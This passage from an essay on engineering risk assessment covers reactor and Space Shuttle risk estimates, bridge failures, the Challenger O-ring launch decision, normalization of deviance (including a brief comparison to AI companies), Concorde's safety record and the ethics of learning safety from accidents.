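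Supporters of nuclear power used the study to help pass a law limiting what companies would have to pay after an accident. This troubled Morris Udall, a congressman who oversaw nuclear policy, and at his request the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the study's method but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in those probabilities, partly because the data were thin and partly because the analysts could not quantify failures with a common cause. In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings and announced that it no longer considered the study's overall estimate reliable.

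People disagreed about how much had changed. Science News titled its 1979 article *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC*, but the NRC told a correspondent that it had not withdrawn its support for the study. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast a television discussion, *Nuclear Reactors*, that month, about ten weeks before the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Henry Kendall, a physicist and critic of the industry, called the study's central findings "technically bankrupt". John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, answered that no nuclear accident at a power plant had killed anyone in over twenty years.

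By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, counts three core-melt accidents in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

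Whether the comparison is fair depends on which reactors it includes. The study covered American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was a quite different Soviet design. At the predicted rate, 15,080 reactor-years should have produced about 0.75 core melts, and the chance of three or more is about 4 percent. Without Chernobyl, there are two accidents in slightly fewer reactor-years, and the chance of two or more is about 17 percent, which is too high to refute the prediction. Counting only American reactors leaves one accident, far too few to estimate a rate. The count could also be higher, because three reactors melted at Fukushima and Benjamin and colleagues treat them as one accident with a single cause. Since the prediction is per reactor, all three should arguably count, although melts caused by the same tsunami are hardly independent evidence.

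Benjamin and colleagues also suggest that the early accident rate was ten times the predicted rate, because two accidents occurred within the first 4,000 reactor-years. But a count that stops soon after an accident nearly always overstates the rate. The fourfold figure is better, but it is weak evidence by itself.

The causes of the accidents undermine the study more than their number does. According to Benjamin and colleagues, Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the study left out when estimating the chance of losing emergency cooling. Chernobyl began with improper actions by operators, which risk analyses of the time did not cover. Only Fukushima came from a kind of event that analysts had already considered. The calculated risk may therefore have been roughly right for the accidents it included, but too low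 overall because it left others out.

### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 12

Estimates for the Space Shuttle differed far more widely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

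Available records should have ruled this out. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought the rate might be perhaps 1 in 50 for mature designs and that special care could bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was out of reach. Every Shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the older rockets had carried no people and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

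Outside analysts had already made their own estimates. Benjamin and colleagues report that a consulting firm, J. H. Wiggins, relied on engineering judgement and estimated between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In 1983 R. K. Weatherwax made more use of past failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's final risk model, which included what the agency had learned in 30 years of flights, to the Shuttle as it had been at the start, and calculated a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight.

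*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. A simple check on each estimate is to calculate the implied probability of at least one loss in 25 flights, assuming the risk was the same on every flight.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| NASA engineers | about 1 in 100 | 22% |
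| Weatherwax | about 1 in 35 | 52% |
| Hamlin, looking back | 1 in 12 | 89% |

One accident is enough to discredit the managers' figure, but not to show which of the last three estimates is most accurate. The 1 in 12 figure was calculated after both Shuttle disasters, so its agreement with the record does not independently confirm it. Still, the most accurate estimate made before the accident was probably the one that relied most on how rockets had performed.

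Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources. It then fell in steps, mostly after disasters. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that it fell by about 40 percent after *Challenger* and 35 percent after *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003. Between those two accidents, the risk rose by about 80 percent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank and more pieces of foam began to hit the vehicle.

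### Estimating what the calculation missed

NASA uses the term "unknown and underappreciated risks" for accident paths that a risk calculation omits or gives too low a probability. Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate how large these risks are compared with the ones analysts do calculate. They ran the Shuttle model twice, first to get Hamlin's retrospective risk for each stage of the programme, and then to represent what a competent analyst would have calculated at the time. For the second run, they imagined that neither disaster had happened, and replaced the probabilities of a booster failure and of damage from debris with the much lower values that NASA assigned at the end of the programme. Just before the 25th flight, the retrospective risk was about five times the risk that the analyst would have calculated.

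That replacement is the weakest step. NASA had redesigned the boosters by the end of the programme, so the low value describes a safer part than the one that flew in 1986. A careful analyst in 1985 could have read that hot gas was damaging the booster seals and might well have chosen a higher value, which would make the ratio less than five. Weatherwax's estimate was only about a third of the retrospective 1 in 12. The factor of five could also be too low, because the final model may still lack accident paths that never happened to destroy a Shuttle. It is best read as a rough guess that the missing risk was several times the calculated one.

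Rockets provide a larger sample. Benjamin and colleagues looked at launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches that made up their first five flights failed, or 28 percent. The failure rate for all launches to 1999 was about 7 percent.

The long-run figure gives most weight to the systems that flew most, and the Soviet Soyuz family alone made over 40 percent of the launches. If the fifteen systems count equally, the long-run failure rate is about 12 percent and the early rate is only 2.3 times as high. Two of the fifteen had made 12 launches or fewer, too few to give a long-run rate, and without them the ratio is about three. So new rockets clearly fail more often, by a factor of perhaps two to four.

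It is less clear that anyone underestimated the risk of these rockets. Most had no probabilistic risk assessment, and their engineers may have expected to lose some of the first few. A high early failure rate shows that a system has undiscovered faults. To tell whether its builders underestimated the risk, we need to compare that rate with their prediction, which is available for the Shuttle and the reactors but not for most of the rockets.

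Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical remedy. NASA routinely adds a margin to estimates of cost and weight, and they want it to do the same for risk. The size of the margin depends on how the system was built:

- No margin for a system that has flown at least 125 times and whose failure rate has levelled off.
- A margin about equal to the calculated risk for a new system with familiar technology, little time pressure and managers who put safety first.
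- About four times the calculated risk if the technology is new, the schedule is tight and cost matters at least as much as safety.
- Up to nine times for a very new technology developed in an extreme hurry.

For example, if NASA would tolerate at most a 1-in-100 chance of losing a crew, a project in the third group would need a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500.

These margins come largely from four programmes: Soyuz, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle. Soyuz had the largest early excess, and Delta, which grew out of an earlier rocket, had almost none. Time pressure and new technology are plausible explanations, but with four cases and half a dozen possible causes, many others would fit as well. The categories were also chosen after it was known how each programme had turned out. A proper test would assign a new spacecraft to a category before its first flight and then count its failures.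 Until then, the margins are educated guesses, but they fit the history better than a margin of zero, which is also a guess.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Multiplying by five makes little difference to a claim of one in a billion, which becomes one in 200 million. Nor is there much reason to think that a factor derived from rockets and reactors would apply to such a small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, approach tiny probabilities in another way. They point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

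P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right. The second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. In the paper's example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

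It is reasonable to assume that at least one scientific argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers were examined as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to make the observation if the Earth had been destroyed.

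But when those researchers corrected the flaw, they arrived at an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. If the reader in the example had set it at one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total risk would have been two in a billion, close to the original report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it for a collider, so their formula cannot produce a trustworthy risk estimate. It still shows which assumptions someone who believes the one-in-a-billion figure has to defend.

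The missing value is easier to find for ordinary engineering, because similar machines have a track record. Suppose somebody in 1985 was 99 percent sure that the reasoning behind the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was sound, and thought that if it wasn't, the Shuttle would fail about once in 50 flights, like a mature solid rocket. The formula gives a risk of about 1 in 4,800, so even someone that confident in the managers' reasoning should have put the risk at about twenty times their estimate.

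Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. One objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils but not for a new reactor or rocket, because people can easily describe how one might kill someone.

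The best remedy they offer is a second argument that does not depend on the first. A later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three separate reasons why black holes would not consume the Earth. One of its authors, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke in a lecture of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Three arguments are better than one, but anyone who multiplies their chances of error assumes that the errors are independent, as the analyst with two pumps did. Physicists who learned from the same textbooks may share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

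### Are the calculations still useful for ranking?

Many engineers would accept all of this and keep calculating. They say they don't need the total to be right, because they use the calculation to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Lewis took this position in 1979. His group recommended that the NRC use risk assessment much more widely, to direct research and inspection to where reactors were weakest. The NRC agreed, and told its staff they could use the study's figures to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any decision. Hamlin likewise defends the Shuttle model as a good way to identify the main sources of risk.

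Even when calculated risks are too low, they can still correctly rank the parts of a system by how likely they are to fail, provided the errors affect every part alike. If all the probabilities in a fault tree are five times too low, for example, their order is still correct. A mistake in the ranking also does less harm than a mistaken decision to launch, since fixing the second-worst weakness first is still an improvement.

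But unknown and underappreciated risks affect some parts more than others. Suppose the tank in the first example also has a valve that fails five times in a million uses and would cause overheating by itself. An analyst who assumes that the pumps fail independently expects them to cause overheating only once in a million uses, and so ranks the valve as the bigger risk. With the 1 percent chance that a failure spreads between pumps, they cause overheating 21 times in a million, and money spent on the valve goes to the smaller problem. The Shuttle's risks would have been misranked in a similar way if NASA had calculated them in 1985, as Benjamin and colleagues imagine. The boosters, which destroyed *Challenger*, and the debris, which destroyed *Columbia*, would have been low on the list.

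A ranking is therefore most reliable for comparing parts that have long records and fail in familiar ways, and the NRC limited such comparisons to cases with adequate data. Lewis himself did not think ranking was enough. In the television discussion, sixteen months after the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, he also called for an outside body to examine every minor reactor incident, as investigators do for aircraft. He wanted it to catch "those things which pure theoretical methodology won't tell us about".

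## How a run of successes weakens caution

Lewis hoped that examining minor incidents would reveal dangers that calculations miss. But an incident that did little harm can also reassure the people who examine it. They reason that the system has worked so far, so its margin must be large. This inference is sometimes sound, but engineers have relied on it when it was not, most famously before the loss of *Challenger*.

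### When past success is good evidence

A long record of success is good evidence that a system will keep working if its design and conditions stay the same. An airline can reasonably trust a type of engine that has run for millions of hours on the kind of route it will keep flying. Evidence from a short record is much weaker. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, this showed with 95% confidence only that the risk of losing a crew was below about 1 in 8 per flight.

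Even a long record of successes is little evidence of how large the safety margin is. A rope that has lifted one tonne a thousand times can hold one tonne, but it might snap at 1.1 tonnes or at ten. To find out, somebody has to load it more heavily or measure how much it stretches.

The inference becomes dangerous when designers act on it by reducing the safety margin. Suppose the first bridge of a new type is three times as strong as it needs to be, and engineers respond to each success by making the next bridge 5 percent weaker relative to its load. The first 22 bridges stand and the 23rd falls. The margin is smallest just before the collapse, when the record of success is longest. Engineers who knew the true margin would stop in time, so these engineers must have misjudged the load or the strength, perhaps by leaving out an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges.

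### Bridges that outgrew their theories

In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, argued that several famous bridges had failed because engineers stretched a successful type of bridge until a secondary effect became decisive. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* reports that they examined 143 accidents and picked out a handful that fit this pattern.

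| Bridge | Collapse | Type | Effect that became decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Trussed cast-iron girder | Beams twisting and buckling sideways |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Truss | Sideways force of the wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of compressed members |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | Oscillation in the wind |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates with small imperfections and welding stresses |

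The approval of the Dee Bridge shows how past successes can weaken caution. In American Scientist (2004), Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian who popularised this pattern, quotes a historian's account of the decision. The government inspector disliked this kind of iron trussing but more or less admitted that he passed the bridge because so many like it seemed successful. The bridge fell the following year, just after workers had added gravel to its roadbed.

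The Tay Bridge is a weaker example. None of its spans was unusually long for the time, and the president of the court of inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". Its failure seems more like negligence than a sound method taken too far.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the best example of this pattern. Leon Moisseiff designed it to be light and slender, with a main span 2,800 feet long, then the third longest in the world, but only 39 feet wide. The span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge.

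Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, developed in the late nineteenth century. When traffic pushes part of a suspension bridge down, the cables change shape, and the weight already hanging from them resists the change. Older methods left out this resistance, which resulted in a stiffer deck than a long, heavy bridge needs. Moisseiff had helped extend the theory to wind, which he treated as a steady sideways push.

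When a shallow bridge deck twists in the wind, it changes the flow of air around it. At some wind speeds the altered flow adds to the twist, so each swing is larger than the last. On 7 November 1940, four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened, its deck began to twist in a wind of about 42 miles per hour and broke up.

Weight and stiffness both suppress this motion. The George Washington Bridge, which had stood since 1931, looked like a precedent because its deck was similarly shallow for its span, but that deck was more than five times as heavy per foot. Its success was therefore poor evidence that a light deck would be stable.

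Wind had been destroying suspension bridges since 1818. John Roebling, the designer of the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and added stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to his own bridges. These additions worked so well that by the 1900s wind failure seemed unlikely, and later designers gradually left them out. In the years before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, other slender suspension bridges had also begun to move in the wind; Brady reports small undulations at the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive ones at the Thousand Islands Bridge. The investigators nevertheless found that Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, had followed accepted practice. Like most of his profession, he could have seen that bridges were moving in ways his theory did not predict.

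### Is there a thirty-year cycle?

The gaps between the collapses are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance of every gap being at least 28 years would be about 1 in 1,400. But that calculation assumes that nobody chose which collapses to list. There are over 460 million ways to pick five accidents from 143, and a great many of those sets would be evenly spaced. Sibly and Walker had engineering reasons for their choices, but those reasons leave room for judgement. Leaving out the Tay Bridge, for example, would create a gap of 60 years.

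Sibly and Walker offered the thirty-year interval only as "a point for discussion". They suggested that this might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next.

Petroski also made a prediction, which is a much better test than a list of past cases. In 1993 he named cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables fixed to towers, as the type most likely to suffer a major failure around 2000. Engineers had originally intended them for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s the spans were approaching 3,000 feet, and the cables of many bridges were shaking in wind and rain.

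No completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed by 2004, and Petroski then proposed two footbridges instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. They opened in 1999 and 2000 and soon closed because they swayed under walking crowds. Their designers had ignored the small sideways push of each footstep, which fits the mechanism, but neither bridge fell. If alarming movement counts as failure, the list should also include the Auckland Harbour Bridge, which swayed under a crowd of protesters in 1975.

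Others have matched events to the cycle even more loosely. Discover magazine suggested that the predicted collapse might have come seven years late, at Minneapolis in 2007, though Petroski excluded that bridge because it failed from undersized connecting plates. In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), he wrote that the next major failure might come around 2030, or that the one due in 2000 might be a bit late, which makes his prediction hard to refute.

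Success could weaken caution even without the cycle, but all the examples of this are bridges that failed. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the previous record span and is still standing. Cable-stayed bridges also grew far beyond their original range, and when their cables shook, engineers fitted dampers. Stretching a successful design is risky, but much depends on how engineers respond when it behaves unexpectedly.

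### The Shuttle's seals

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters often behaved in ways NASA had not expected. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick and 12 feet across, sealed each joint against hot gas. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, based the joint on the one in the Titan III rocket, which had a very good record. But according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the pressure off its O-ring, while the Shuttle's O-rings had only putty in front of them.

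In a 1977 test, pressure bent the booster joint open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that the design was unacceptable. NASA kept the design but used thicker shims and larger O-rings.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them, and NASA did not consider the damage in its readiness review for the next flight. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, so NASA decided to accept some erosion. This left a margin of about 5 percent, though later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

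In January 1985 a Shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, and soot blew past the main ring in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol noted that cold made this more likely, but judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". In April the main ring in another joint, at the rocket's nozzle, never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and only the backup ring held the gas. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six.

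Mulloy thought the nozzle failure had occurred because putty hid a faulty ring during a leak test at 100 pounds per square inch, and that testing at 200 would prevent a repeat. But the tests themselves blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights when engineers tested them at 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100, and 88 percent at 200.

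Officials also argued that they had "a safety factor of three", because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail. Feynman objected that this misused the term. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because its designers did not mean the beam to crack. He was not reassured by Thiokol's calculated maximum either, because it came from a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve.

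Feynman's objection is compatible with tolerating some damage. Boeing, for example, allowed for cracks in the 737's skin but set and tested its limit in advance, whereas NASA set its limit for the O-rings only after the damage appeared. Even someone who accepted the 0.090-inch limit had good reason to distrust the calculation once a ring had lost 0.171 inches.

Feynman found a similar shift in the Shuttle's main engines. The FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

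### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at the next morning's planned launch time. In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. One of his engineers, Roger Boisjoly, explained that cold rubber is harder and would move into the gap more slowly. When Thiokol pulled metal plates away from a ring in a bench test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact, while one at 50°F had still not caught up after ten minutes. (The test omitted the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place in a real joint.)

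NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but would not go against it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April under it.

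Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for a delay, but the senior manager, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. The next day, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

### What the flight record could have told them

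The participants had discussed seven earlier flights with damage to the joints between segments. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the graph of these flights, which shows damage at both ends of the temperature range and no clear trend. The graph leaves out the flights without damage because people thought those flights contributed no information about the effect of temperature.

The 16 flights without damage all took place at 66°F or above. Excluding a flight whose boosters sank, damage occurred on all four flights below 66°F but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250.

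All four cold flights came after engineers had raised the pressure of the leak test on these joints to 200 pounds per square inch. Among the 15 flights from that point on, damage still occurred on all four cold flights and on only two of the eleven warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones is about 1 in 90, so the higher test pressure does not account for the pattern.

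*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) used data from all 23 flights to estimate the probability that the booster joints would fail catastrophically at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch. The estimate was at least 13 percent, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F.

The 13 percent figure is uncertain because no Shuttle had flown below 53°F and no joint had yet failed catastrophically. Even the estimated chance of damage to a ring at 31°F depends on the analyst's assumptions. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) estimates it at 87 percent when starting from engineers' beliefs about cold seals, and 99 percent when starting from no particular belief. The joint that failed was probably colder than 31°F, since Thiokol later calculated its temperature at 16°F, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report.

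A 13 percent chance of disaster should have stopped the launch. But *Challenger*'s seals also had an 87 percent chance of holding, and if they had held, NASA would have had a successful launch at 31°F to cite the next time it considered launching in the cold.

### Drift or a knowing gamble?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found what she called the normalization of deviance. People notice that a system departs from its design, analyse the departure and decide to accept it. When nothing bad follows, they begin to regard it as normal, and a slightly larger departure then seems like a small step. In Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. In her view, engineering analysis and repeated success had convinced both engineers and managers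 that it was safe to fly.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in a way similar to NASA. It contrasts the "amoral calculator", who knowingly breaks a rule after weighing the likely gain against the risk, with the people Vaughan describes, who sincerely believed the launch was safe. Punishment might deter a calculator, but it would do little to change people who think they are following the rules. NASA's procedures, for example, did let Mulloy waive his own launch constraint.

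The rival account is that managers overrode a clear warning because they were under pressure to launch. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls *Challenger* "a lesson in how not to listen to one's safety team". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Presidential Commission found that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to tell senior officials.

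Vaughan's explanation fits most of the years of erosion well. In August 1985 Thiokol told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying, and Boisjoly testified to the commission that he had been comfortable with this under normal conditions. But the acceptance was never complete. He had warned his managers in July that a failed joint could cost lives. In December Thiokol asked NASA to list the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the request, told the commission he did so because he was asked to.

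Normalization explains the decision to launch, made the night before, less well. NASA had justified erosion by arguing that it stayed within past experience, and by that standard a launch 22 degrees colder than any before it needed a new justification. Engineers who had put up with erosion for years objected when the launch fell outside that experience. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that a booster was ready, but that evening he felt he had to prove it was not. This departed from NASA's norms, and Mulloy's remark about April suggests that the schedule was part of the reason.

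Mulloy did have technical reasons. In two small tests at 30°F, a ring had sealed in time, though not in a real joint. The engineers' case was also weaker than it looks in hindsight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued for a delay but told the commission that the data were "not totally conclusive". Even so, the launch was hubris, whether or not the managers believed what they said, because they had little evidence that the seals would work at 31°F and the engineers had just told them so.

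A more general difficulty with Vaughan's idea is that accepting a departure from the design is often the right decision. Most of the Shuttle's thousands of waivers led to no accident. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry it covered. If normalization is that common, finding it in an organisation does not show that a disaster is coming. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies show how normalization works, but not how often it ends in failure.

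After the conference on 27 January, Mulloy spoke by telephone to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle programme. He warned Aldrich that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas but did not mention the O-rings, which looks like concealment. Mulloy told the commission that he raised the seas because they were outside the limits in the written launch criteria, whereas no criterion covered the temperature of the joints.

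## The ethics of learning safety through harm

After the *Challenger* accident, NASA redesigned the booster joints, and none of them failed in the Shuttle's remaining 110 flights. The seven astronauts did not have to die for that improvement, because a pressure test nine years before the accident had shown the joint bending open. But engineers have learned some things about safety only by putting machines into service and studying what went wrong. Airliners became safe largely in this way, so anyone who objects to learning from accidents has to account for their history.

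### How airliners became so reliable

According to Downer, regulators predict a new airliner's reliability mainly from how earlier models have performed. Once they are satisfied that the changes will do no harm, they expect the new model to be about as reliable.

They can do this because of design stability, the practice of keeping new designs close to old ones so that the old service record still applies. Manufacturers expected electronic flight controls and composite materials to save weight and fuel, but waited to put them into airliners until air forces had used them for decades.

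A long record and a stable design are enough to predict an aircraft's reliability. To improve it, the industry also has to redesign aircraft after accidents and near misses, and investigators have sometimes searched the ocean floor for years to find out what to change. Most of the lessons are narrow, such as how one part behaves in an unusual combination of circumstances, so many would be useless for a completely different aircraft.

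According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the rate of fatal accidents was 60 percent lower in the past decade than in the one before. But since 1959, accidents involving commercial jets have killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others, some of whom were on the ground nearby. (The count leaves out Soviet, Russian and Chinese aircraft, and the Air India crash of 2025, whose cause was still undetermined.) Engineers learned nothing new from many of these accidents, but what they learned from others is part of the reason flying is so safe today.

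### Concorde's short record

Downer's example of an airliner without these advantages is Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It cruised at more than twice the speed of other airliners, so its designers needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, and a nose that tilted to let the pilots see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and one crashed after taking off from Paris in July 2000.

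Downer contrasts Concorde's roughly 50,000 flights with 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period, but both figures look wrong. In *Celebrating Concorde*, British Airways says its Concordes made just under 50,000 flights, so Downer's total seems to leave out Air France. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) gives Concorde one loss at a rate of 11.36 per million departures, which implies about 88,000 flights. The same table implies about 100 million flights for the older 737 models. Newer models cannot account for the rest of Downer's 232 million, because they entered service only in the late 1990s, when all the world's jets made fewer than 20 million flights a year. The 737 therefore flew roughly a thousand times as often as Concorde, rather than almost five thousand times, but that difference is still large enough to support Downer's main point.

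His claim that the crash made Concorde ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners is weaker. One loss in 88,000 flights is about seven times the average rate for all jets up to 2003. But an airliner of average safety would have had about a one in seven chance of at least one loss in that many flights, so the record does not establish that Concorde was unusually dangerous. Concorde's 24 years without losing an aircraft before the crash did not establish that it was safe either. By the rule of three, they showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 29,000 per flight, which is twenty times the average.

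Concorde's operators had some warning before the crash that killed 113 people. The crash began when a tyre burst and the debris ruptured a fuel tank. French investigators counted 57 earlier tyre failures, six of which had pierced a tank. Engineers lined the tanks with Kevlar and fitted stronger tyres only after the crash.

### Early use as an experiment

When an industry learns about an aircraft's safety by putting it into service, later passengers get a safer aircraft because earlier ones were harmed. The moral argument against this has four steps.

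1. A developer who releases a technology whose safety nobody has measured is experimenting on the people exposed to it.
2. Experiments on people are acceptable only with their consent, limits on the harm and a fair spread of the risk.
3. Early users and bystanders often get none of these.
4. Releasing such a technology therefore often wrongs them, even if other people benefit later.

The sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) point out in *Society as a laboratory* that society forgives scientists' mistakes because a laboratory normally contains them. The scientists can interrupt an experiment, or its effects are too small to matter. But some questions about a reactor or a pesticide can be answered only outside the laboratory, where mistakes affect everyone. The people making those mistakes may still expect a scientist's freedom to be wrong.

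One of Krohn and Weyer's cases is dioxin, a poison that contaminated some herbicides sold from about 1950. Workers who made the herbicides developed a severe skin disease. In 1957 the German manufacturer Boehringer wrote to other producers about the danger and about a cleaner process it had developed, but the American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. During the Vietnam War, American forces sprayed large quantities of a contaminated herbicide, Agent Orange, and data collected in Vietnam linked the herbicides to birth defects. In a later lawsuit, Dow's opponents complained that the company had done no research on long-term exposure. Krohn and Weyer reply that "the exposure was the research process".

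That reply is almost too generous to Dow, since researchers are expected to examine their results. Krohn and Weyer themselves say that an experiment needs hypotheses, a way to observe the effects, and an organised research process. Many product launches have none of these. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of essays on technology as experiment, reports similar doubts from two philosophers. Hansson wants to keep experiments distinct from mere observation, and Kroes argues that the usual idea of experimental control loses its meaning when a whole society is under study.

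Arguing that a release is not an experiment because nobody is recording what happens does little to help a developer, since the people exposed bear the same risk and nobody learns from it. But the objection does weaken the second step. The rules on consent come from research, and outside research people constantly expose one another to risks without asking. Drivers, for example, don't need a pedestrian's permission to drive past her. Critics therefore need some other reason to require more of a new technology than of an old one, and the best candidate is that nobody knows how large the new risk is.

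Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, whose textbook *Ethics in Engineering* first appeared in 1983, thought that engineers should obtain informed consent from the people they put at risk. When engineers cannot identify each person, Martin and Schinzinger would accept the consent of a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure, provided the relevant information is widely available.

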